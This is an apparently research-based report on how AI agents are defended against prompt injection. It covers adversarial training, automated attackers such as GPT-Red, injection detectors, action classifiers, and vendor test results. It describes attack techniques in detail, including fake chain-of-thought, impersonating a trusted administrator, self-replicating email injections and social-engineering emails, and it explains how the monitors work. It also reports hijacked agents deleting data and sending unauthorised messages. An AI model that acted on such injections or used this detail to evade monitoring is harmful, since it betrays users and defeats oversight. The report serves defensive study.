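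The researchers tested six versions of the model, saved at different points while it was being trained to resist attacks in follow-up messages. These attacks succeeded 18% of the time (173 of 960), compared with 41.4% for the untrained model. When the researchers put the same text in a retrieved document, it succeeded 53% of the time (509 of 960), compared with 65.5% for the untrained model. Training seems to have helped much more against attacks in follow-up messages than against those in retrieved documents.

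The document was more effective even though the instruction hierarchy gives retrieved text less authority than a user's message. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a document looks more authoritative than a casual remark. They caution that the formatting and position of the text also changed, so they can't isolate the cause.

Their method, also called TRACER, trains the model on attacks in the places where it will encounter them. The reward is a weighted sum of five scores:

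- a correct final answer (0.25)
- valid steps of reasoning (0.25)
- consistency with the model's earlier reasoning (0.20)
- an appropriate response to new evidence (0.20)
- brevity (0.10)

The evidence score serves much the same purpose as R_util. It rewards the model for keeping a correct answer when the new text is false and for correcting a wrong answer when the new text is valid, so the model can't get the full reward by ignoring every document. TRACER also penalizes the model for departing from correct earlier reasoning when the new text is false.

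After the model was trained on retrieved documents, attacks in such documents succeeded 6.1% of the time, down from 65.5%. Most of the improvement came from training on this kind of attack, because a reward for correct answers alone lowered the rate to 21.3%. The five-part reward lowered it to 13.8%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 6.1%. In another test, the researchers put useful evidence and an injection in the same document. The model still used the evidence well, and the injection changed a correct answer 13.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% before training.

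Training on documents again only partly protected the model against attacks placed elsewhere. Attacks still succeeded 25.7% of the time in tool outputs and 26.5% of the time in messages from other agents. Training on both documents and tool outputs gave the lowest average success rate for a model of this size, 13.9% across all four places.

These experiments differ greatly from attacks on an agent with access to someone's email. The model used no tools, and a successful attack only made it get a mathematics problem wrong. It also had its own correct answer in its context before the attack arrived, which an agent reading a webpage for the first time would not have. The researchers tested TRACER training only on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the attacks came mostly from templates. When they reworded the attacks, the success rate rose from 6.1% to 10.0%. Attacks written with the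 defense in mind succeeded 23.8% of the time.

### Overfitting to known attacks

A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule. It might learn to ignore any sentence containing "disregard your instructions" but still follow a politely worded order in a webpage. If every training injection came at the end of a document, it might learn to ignore the end. SecAlign++ varies the position of its injections to prevent this. But a model can also overfit to wording, subject matter or tools, and a test whose attacks resemble the training examples won't reveal the problem.

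Google's researchers found that testing a model with injections developed against an older one can be misleading. In a set of 1,799 prompts, injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model, but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had undergone adversarial training. The researchers then let automated attackers develop new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. In one scenario, which had not been part of the training, the attacker tried to steal a passport number through a calendar tool. The best method succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% against Gemini 2.0.

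The training did help in a similar scenario with an email tool, which had been part of the training. There, the same attack method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. Averaged over three attack methods and both scenarios, the rate fell by about 47 percentage points. Still, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* acknowledges that the researchers would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks.

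The results for SecAlign++ support the same conclusion. Dhouib and colleagues found that only 1.1% of fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against their SecAlign++ version of Gemma. Chen and colleagues applied the recipe to Qwen3.6-27B, and an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task succeeded on 78.8% of the tasks. The gap between these figures is a strong reason not to rely on the lower one, though it doesn't measure overfitting exactly because the models and the ways of counting differ.

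Chen and colleagues reduced the 78.8% to 8.8% by combining their new training objective with much stronger training attacks, which an automated search had refined to defeat the model. A model learns less from a fixed set of attacks as it gets better at resisting them, so OpenAI has trained a separate model to keep finding new ones.

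## Training against an automated attacker

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before anyone else does. People do this well but slowly, and they can't write enough varied attacks to train a model on. In November 2025, OpenAI listed automated red-teaming, in which a model attacks the system, among its training techniques against prompt injection. It has since described two automated attackers, one for its Atlas browser and a more general one called GPT-Red.

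### The attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model views webpages and clicks and types as the user would, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack this agent.

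1. The attacker thinks of an injection and sends it to a simulator before committing to it.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary.
4. The attacker submits a final version, and training reinforces the behavior that led to successful attacks.

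The attacker learns much more from the agent's reasoning record than whether an attack worked. If the agent read the injection and dismissed it as suspicious, the attacker can see why and change the wording. OpenAI doesn't show these records to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it can handle goals that take many steps, but success is rare and comes late. An agent might need dozens of steps to make a bank transfer, and the attacker scores nothing unless the transfer happens. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, address this in their own attacker, AutoInject, by adding a comparison to the reward:

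R = αA + βU + γP

A is 1 if the agent carries out the injected action, and U is 1 if it completes the user's task. P is a second model's estimate of the probability that the new attack is better than the best one so far, so two failed attacks can get different scores. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts, and the researchers adjust γ during training so that P doesn't outweigh real successes once they appear. Including U favors attacks that let the agent finish the user's task, and users are less likely to notice these attacks.

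AutoInject uses a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and makes up to 260 attempts for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, it succeeded 58% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written template.

OpenAI gave no success rates for the Atlas attacker, but said it could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated methods produced only a particular phrase or a single unwanted tool call. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive and never wrote the reply.

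### From a new attack to an update

OpenAI uses each new class of attack to improve the agent. It trains updated versions of the model against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently work. By the time of the December 2025 post, it had given all Atlas users a model trained this way.

Records of successful attacks can also expose weaknesses outside the model. OpenAI uses them to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it places in the model's context, and other safeguards. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate that technique in the same process and train against it.

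Nolan (2025) focused on OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, a news report on the post. OpenAI says its more modest aim is to find attacks before outsiders do, fix them faster and make successful attacks require more resources.

### What GPT-Red can see and change

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as a recent production model receives. They call this the largest documented safety training run. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep general skills such as following instructions. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because releasing it would give attackers a tool built to defeat OpenAI's models.

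A threat model defines what an attacker can see and change. Under its threat model, GPT-Red can alter one tool response or a small set of files that have no special authority. For example, if an agent searches the web, GPT-Red can replace one of the results, but it can't change how the search tool works. If an agent is making slides, GPT-Red can edit a market report that the agent downloaded, but not the user's standing instructions.

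GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original version of the text it will alter. It can also make a limited number of attempts against the model it is attacking, called the defender. Afterward, it sometimes receives the full record of what the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each token. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because GPT-Red works from the defender's responses and not its parameters, but it provides far more information than a stranger would get by emailing someone's AI assistant.

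Each task also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing simulated private data or getting the defender to run untrusted code or delete a directory.

### How GPT-Red tries out an attack

GPT-Red has a terminal, where it can write files and run programs, and a tool for querying the defender. It saves a draft attack in a file and gives the file's location to the tool. Software then inserts the attack in the chosen place and runs the defender from there. The tool returns a record of the run, the token probabilities and feedback from other models acting as judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again.

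GPT-Red can also write programs to test attacks in bulk. In one example, it wrote a script that sent the defender several versions of an attack five times each and counted the answers. In another, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of revision helps. They had a model with no special training as an attacker attack a defender on tasks from IH-Challenge. The attacker either made independent attempts or used the query tool, which let it learn from each failure before trying again. With the same number of queries, it broke the defender on more tasks when it could revise its attacks, and the advantage was clearest when the number of queries was large.

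### The self-play loop

In self-play, an attacking model and defending models train against each other at the same time. All start as models that already reason well. Each round has seven steps.

1. The training software selects a task, which includes a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool call, and a goal that suits the task. The goal might be to make the defender send an API key, a kind of password for an online service, to an outside address. GPT-Red receives the information that the threat model allows.
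3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender until it is satisfied or runs out of time, then submits one. The software discards the trial runs.
4. Automated checks decide whether the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The software inserts the submitted attack and resumes the defender from that point.
6. Graders determine whether GPT-Red achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
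7. Reinforcement learning updates GPT-Red and the defender based on their rewards.

Unlike the attacker used for IH-Challenge, GPT-Red learns across tasks, so it becomes more likely to reuse a strategy that worked once. The defender then encounters that strategy more often and learns to resist it, so GPT-Red has to find another.

Wallace and colleagues observed this pattern in a smaller experiment on IH-Challenge. The attack success rate rose as the attacker found strategies and fell as the defender learned to resist them. The early attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later ones included what the researchers call fake chain-of-thought, text that imitates the defender's private reasoning. A defender that mistakes this text for its own reasoning treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same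 attack, which fits their finding that models often judge a passage's source by its style.

### Validity checks and rewards

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loose rule. Without checks, GPT-Red could succeed by changing text that no real attacker could reach, or by breaking the tool's output so badly that the task made no sense. Programs and language models therefore check each submission. They may require an attack to match the tool's normal format or stay under a length limit. Wallace and colleagues inspected samples and judged the checks highly effective, but they give no error rate.

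Attackers can also exploit the grader. In one IH-Challenge task, the developer's instructions banned emojis and unusual symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won even though no reasonable developer would have objected to the defender's response. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use such tricks. Training on these tricks could teach a model to be wary of harmless requests, which is one reason to measure refusals well.

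The rewards for attacker and defender are usually not exact opposites. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender must both resist the injection and finish the user's task, as in Hu and colleagues' joint reward. Wallace and colleagues don't publish a formula, however, or say how much each part counts. The rewards for direct injections are often symmetric, because those tasks mostly test whether the defender kept to a rule.

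### Many defenders at once

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. That made it less useful for training, because a defender would learn to resist little else. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single strategy defeats all of them, so GPT-Red does better if it first probes each defender for weaknesses.

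To check this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each model. They also trained only the attacker while the defender stayed fixed. The attacker became good at defeating that defender, but did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself.

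### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

OpenAI already has many tasks for teaching models to search, write code and use tools. Wallace and colleagues converted these into attack environments by pausing a task at a tool call and letting GPT-Red edit part of what the tool returned. GPT-Red can therefore practice on a wide range of realistic tasks, and OpenAI can also convert the tasks it builds for new abilities.

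The converted tasks cover several kinds of work:

- In browsing tasks, GPT-Red edits the text of one website before the defender reads it.
- In tasks with connectors, it edits an email or the description of a calendar event.
- In function-calling tasks, which imitate the tools that outside developers build, it replaces one tool output.
- In coding tasks, it edits selected files or the output of a command.

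In some image-based environments, the defender operates a computer through screenshots, and GPT-Red can alter an advertisement or a comment on the page. In others, GPT-Red uses an image generator to add a picture to search results or replace a retrieved document. A replacement has to keep every fact the defender needs to answer the user, because otherwise the defender couldn't complete its task and the reward for completing it would be meaningless. In one example, GPT-Red produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with an attacker's web address printed on it.

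GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, with separate rewards based on how harmful the defender's answer is. It has trained less on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks than on ordinary text injections.

### How good an attacker GPT-Red is

Self-play takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether an attacker that needs less would work as well. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model with a prompt, a fixed model that could also query the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. They measured the defenders' resistance to direct injections they hadn't trained on. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The experiment covered only direct injections, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage carries over to agents reading webpages and email.

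The researchers also saved copies of the attacker and defender at different points in training and matched them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at defeating every version of the defender, including older ones. This suggests that the attacker was gaining general skill and not just forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which human red-teamers attacked agents through their tools. The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios or the goals. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it submitted a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could query the defender, but not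 as well as GPT-Red.

Some of the gap between 84% and 13% probably comes from the query tool rather than greater skill at writing attacks. GPT-5.1 was also an easy target by mid-2026. It had been trained in the instruction hierarchy but not against strong automated attackers. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by the company Andon Labs, talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and could set prices and order stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practice on. It had to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three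 goals on the real agent by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

Attacks developed in simulation also worked on the live system, which is better evidence of practical danger than a simulation score alone. But the simulation closely matched the real agent, and an outside attacker might not be able to build such a simulation. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of its announcement.

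In another test, GPT-Red attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had to steal data in ten scenarios it hadn't trained on, and it could move between them and apply what it learned in one to the next. Wallace and colleagues ran the test three times each with GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 as the attacker. The two did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. GPT-Red's special training seems to matter most when simple attacks no longer work.

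### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI first trained GPT-Red through self-play against many defenders that improved alongside it, then used it to write injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI most wanted to protect, was not one of the defenders in self-play. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes RETA, a research method that also trains the attacker before the defender, but RETA's attacker learns against a fixed model.

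Earlier OpenAI models trained on attacks from less powerful versions of GPT-Red. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues' paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.2 may therefore not be a fair example of a model without such training, but GPT-5.1 predates the practice in both accounts.

The researchers measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. For each broad type of work, such as web search, they also kept one dataset out of training, and they left out agentic coding entirely. The table shows the main results.

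| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, unused datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks in the 2025 competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, querying the model as it worked | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
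| Direct injections using fake chain-of-thought | An earlier automated attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |

OpenAI's announcement also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the company's hardest direct injection test one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. It scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools.

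The results vary widely partly because the tests differ in difficulty. The failure rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, applies only to direct injections and is weak evidence of how a model would handle a hostile webpage. The tests with 50% to 89% resistance include attacks that the researchers selected because they had worked especially well. Wallace and colleagues also warn that ambiguous tasks and grading errors prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests, so not every failure is a successful attack.

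The figure of under 4% is not directly comparable with the 84% against GPT-5.1, although both come from the same scenarios. The lower figure is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, while OpenAI describes the higher one as the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded. OpenAI also tested the model alone, without the safeguards that surround it in a product, so a real attacker would face additional obstacles. The most reliable evidence of improvement is that GPT-Red's success rate in that test fell with each successive model from GPT-5.3 onward.

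### When the attacker also sets the test

GPT-Red wrote the injections that GPT-5.6 trained on and most of those in its tests. GPT-5.6 might have learned to recognize patterns specific to GPT-Red's injections rather than injections in general, which would still raise its score on tests that GPT-Red wrote.

OpenAI kept some sets of attacks out of training, which answers part of this concern. GPT-5.6 couldn't have learned to resist the stronger half of the attacks just by memorizing the weaker half, and its resistance on coding tasks can't come from having seen attacks on coding tasks. But GPT-Red wrote all of the attacks, so any kind of attack it can't come up with is missing from both training and testing.

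The human attacks from the competition come from a different source, so GPT-5.6's perfect score on them is useful evidence that it learned something more general. But the test was not very demanding, because people succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against the much weaker GPT-5.1 and wrote their attacks months before GPT-5.6 existed. As Google found with Gemini 2.5, old attacks can make a model look more robust than it is.

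In the test where GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but its parameters did not change. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against GPT-5.5 and other earlier or experimental models. The defender was therefore trained last, whereas in practice attackers usually adapt after the defender's training is finished.

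A stricter test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 before measuring its robustness. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this with small models, training a separate attacker for the original and each defended version. Training an attacker can substantially change the result. Meta-SecAlign-70B withstood all the usual hand-written templates, but AutoInject succeeded against it 21.88% of the time.

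Wallace and colleagues report no such test of GPT-5.6. They plan to train stronger attackers against each new model and expect each generation to improve the next, which they call a flywheel. The plan assumes future attackers will find failures in GPT-5.6 and its successors that GPT-Red missed. OpenAI says in its announcement that self-play has continued to find new threats that break existing models as it has grown in scale.

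### Whether GPT-5.6 became less useful

Anyone deciding whether to use a model trained this way needs to know whether the training has made it refuse legitimate work. Wallace and colleagues say they built tests for excessive refusal, but their paper contains no results from them. OpenAI says in its announcement that all normal capabilities were unaffected and that GPT-5.6 became more robust by resisting malicious instructions, not by refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement contains no figures.

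The claim is plausible because the defender's reward depends on finishing the user's task. But such a reward did not always prevent a loss of usefulness in experiments by Hu and colleagues, and a general test of capabilities could miss the refusals that Dhouib and colleagues found. OpenAI could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing GPT-5.6's scores, with and without the training against GPT-Red, on tasks that require an agent to follow a tool's guidance.

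### Attacks that spread themselves

GPT-Red searches for attacks that achieve the goals its developers set, so its coverage depends on which goals they choose. In June 2026, a new goal led to the discovery of a new weakness. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against automated attacks, it required injections to achieve the usual goals and also make the defender repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it.

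The attacker found ways to do this. In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email told the agent to write in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end of its reply. The agent did so, and its reply carried the same instructions to the recipient. In a more harmful example, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file.

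An attacker based on GPT-5.4 mini found both of these against a defender based on the same model. GPT-5.5 found a more complicated attack on another copy of GPT-5.5, which followed a chain of Slack messages and then reposted the injection. This chain is hard to represent in GPT-Red's usual threat model, which lets the attacker change only one tool response or a few files.

In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) points out that each example shows one agent copying an injection, not an injection spreading through a series of agents. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. It published the finding in September because it considered this type of attack new, although Greshake and colleagues had anticipated in 2023 that injections could spread by email. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of the goals in GPT-Red's training, and it expects future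 models to resist it better as a result.

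## Detecting injections as they arrive and responding to them

Training a model to resist a new kind of injection requires producing a new version of the model. Detection works outside the model and is quicker to change. A separate program, usually a classifier, reads content as it enters the context and estimates the probability that it contains an injection. If the estimate passes a threshold, the program flags the content and the developer's software responds. OpenAI calls these programs monitors, and Anthropic calls its current ones probes.

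A detector's detection rate, also called recall, is the share of injections it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless content it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates.

### What the detectors scan

Anthropic looks for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page's interface. The white letters in the vendor's email are hidden text, and a deceptive interface element might be a fake security notice with a button to click. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which introduced the company's browser extension in August 2025, describes some less obvious hiding places. Attackers can put commands in form fields in a page's code that never appear on screen, or in the text of a web address or tab title. An agent may read all of these, though few people would notice them.

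A detector has to cover whatever the agent reads. Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent, worked from screenshots, so its monitor scanned screenshots. If an agent uses connectors, the detector also has to scan their output. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where developers share code. The connector can pass every check for malicious software and still load a project description that contains an injection.

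Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this causes some delay, because after a theft the log would contain only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. A small, fast model can do the inspection because it doesn't have to work on the user's task.

### What can follow a flag

Suppose a detector flags the vendor's message while an agent is summarizing ten new emails. The developer's software could respond in several ways.

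| Response | What happens in the email example | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model | The model reads the message with a warning attached | Usually very little |
| Block the content | The model summarizes the other nine messages | The user may miss a real message |
| Ask the user | The agent waits for approval before its next step | The user loses time and may start approving without looking |
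| Stop the task | The user gets no summary | The user has to start again |

Anthropic mostly responds to suspected injections by warning the model. In its coding agent, Claude Code, the probe adds a warning to the context before passing on the flagged result, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The warning tells Claude to treat the content as suspect and follow what the user actually asked for. In the browser, it also tells Claude to check with the user before acting if necessary, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. A warning makes an injection easier to resist, but only if the model heeds it.

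Operator's monitor paused the agent when it detected a suspected injection on the screen. OpenAI now says its systems block injection attempts in real time, but does not explain whether they remove the text or stop the agent.

Anthropic also runs a classifier on the actions Claude is about to take. In Claude Code's auto mode, this classifier replaces the user's approval for many actions. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or Claude's own explanations. Anthropic leaves out the tool outputs so that an injection can't influence the classifier directly, and the explanations so that a hijacked agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action.

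When this classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops Claude and hands the decision to a person. If Claude is running with nobody to ask, the software ends the process.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if injections are rare. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector flags 90% of injections and 1% of harmless pages. For every 10,000 pages, it will on average flag 0.9 poisoned pages and about 100 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

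0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

More generally, if π is the share of pages with an injection, r is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching every injection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless page in 11,000 for half its alarms to be real.

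OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the figures needed to repeat the calculation for a real product. The monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens (0.34%). OpenAI also reports a precision of 90%, meaning 90% of the monitor's flags on its test set were correct. But precision depends on how many injections the test set contains. If only one screen in 10,000 had an injection, just under 3% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

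The real frequency of prompt injections is unknown and surely varies. In November 2025 OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection widely, which suggests a low rate for ordinary browsing. The rate could be much higher in an executive's inbox.

False alarms also add up over a long task. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Few people would use an agent that abandoned its work that often. A developer can therefore attach a warning on fairly weak evidence, but should stop the task only if the false alarm rate is much lower or the agent's action is much more dangerous.

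When Anthropic's action classifier blocks an action, Claude can try another approach. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. At that rate, about a third of sessions with 100 tool calls would include at least one mistaken block, and Anthropic decided that ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. Because Claude can continue, a mistaken block usually requires only one retry.

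Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.4% made the classifier miss more attacks. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err toward blocking. This stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls. A second stage reasons about the flagged calls and clears most of them. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, the first stage alone missed 1.8%, while the two stages together missed 5.7%.

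### Anthropic's browser tests

In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The agent ran in an experimental mode that let it take most actions without asking the user. The new protections cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of about 53%.

In one case, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted them. With the protections in place, it identified the email as likely phishing and did nothing. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, including the hidden form fields, the attack success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

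This improvement can't all be attributed to detection, because Anthropic had also rewritten Claude's instructions and blocked some categories of risky website, and had only begun to build and test its more advanced classifiers. Willison (2025) called the remaining 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

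In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models against an adaptive attacker, running each model on its own, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved safeguards. The last two columns below show the share of otherwise successful attacks that each set of safeguards stopped, calculated as 1 − (attack success rate with safeguards ÷ attack success rate for the model on its own).

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | Stopped by old | Stopped by improved |
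|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 22.5% | 85.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 21.7% | 86.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 82.5% |

These shares are approximate because an adaptive attacker may use different attacks when the safeguards are on. The old safeguards may have had no effect on attacks against Opus 4.5, since a difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be chance with 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per figure. The improved safeguards stopped at least 80% of otherwise successful attacks on every model. Anthropic had improved both its classifiers and its response to flags, but the published figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

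#### Results since November 2025

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack in its earlier browser test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without probes or the action classifier. It replaced that test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional red-teamers. On the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time against the model alone and 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards available in November 2025.

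Those safeguards therefore stopped only about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 82.5% in the November test. Anthropic had also changed the grader and let the model reason before acting, so the attacks were not the only difference between the tests. But given how large the drop was, the November safeguards were probably much better at catching familiar attacks than new ones.

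Anthropic's newer safeguards did far better on the harder test. With probes and the action classifier running, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios where little harm was possible. Without these safeguards, the rate for Opus 5 was 3.8%. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the improvement came from scanning content and how much from checking actions.

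The safeguards matter more for some models than others. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 with extended thinking, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. If that test is comparable to the one in August, the safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that would have succeeded against Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That result presumably includes the safeguards, since the system card gives 3.70% for the model alone.

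Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with the safeguards in place. The test combined attack techniques already known to work, and the page warns that new ones may get through.

An outside test gives some evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, 72 would be too few to rule out a success rate of around 4% in other scenarios.

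### Updating detectors after release

After one red-teaming session found attacks that Operator's monitor missed, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The company can also keep a monitor when it replaces the model. In May 2025, it gave Operator a new model but kept the same monitor, which it called the "primary layer of defense" (OpenAI, 2025). Without the monitor, 20% of the injections in OpenAI's test still succeeded against the new model.

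ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined a browser with a terminal and connectors, so a successful injection could do more damage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows why the company did not rely on training alone. When the model used its visual browser, it ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in tests based on red-teaming scenarios. It resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to find sensitive data and then send it out. OpenAI added several monitors and filters for different types of injection but published no detection or false alarm rates for them.

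OpenAI learns about new attacks from several sources. Security companies attacked ChatGPT agent before its release, and OpenAI pays outside researchers who demonstrate a realistic way to expose users' data. Its monitors can also catch people who use OpenAI's platform to develop injections, sometimes before they try them on anyone. OpenAI can then update the monitors to block the attack and use the attack in training, as it does for Atlas.

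Anthropic keeps a library of attacks found by its automated attackers, by outside red-teamers and by monitoring real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to improve future models and existing safeguards.

Each company has to discover an attack before it can respond. This may take a while if the only trace is a tool call that looks legitimate. A fast update then protects later users but doesn't undo the theft.

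### Injections that look like ordinary requests

Early injections were often easy to recognize. An attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to any AI model that read it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that as models got better at ignoring such orders, attackers turned to social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving away information or access.

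OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers used to attack ChatGPT in 2025. It begins as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and lists plausible office tasks, such as finalizing job descriptions. It then claims that the user's assistant is fully authorized to retrieve employee profiles, and asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time.

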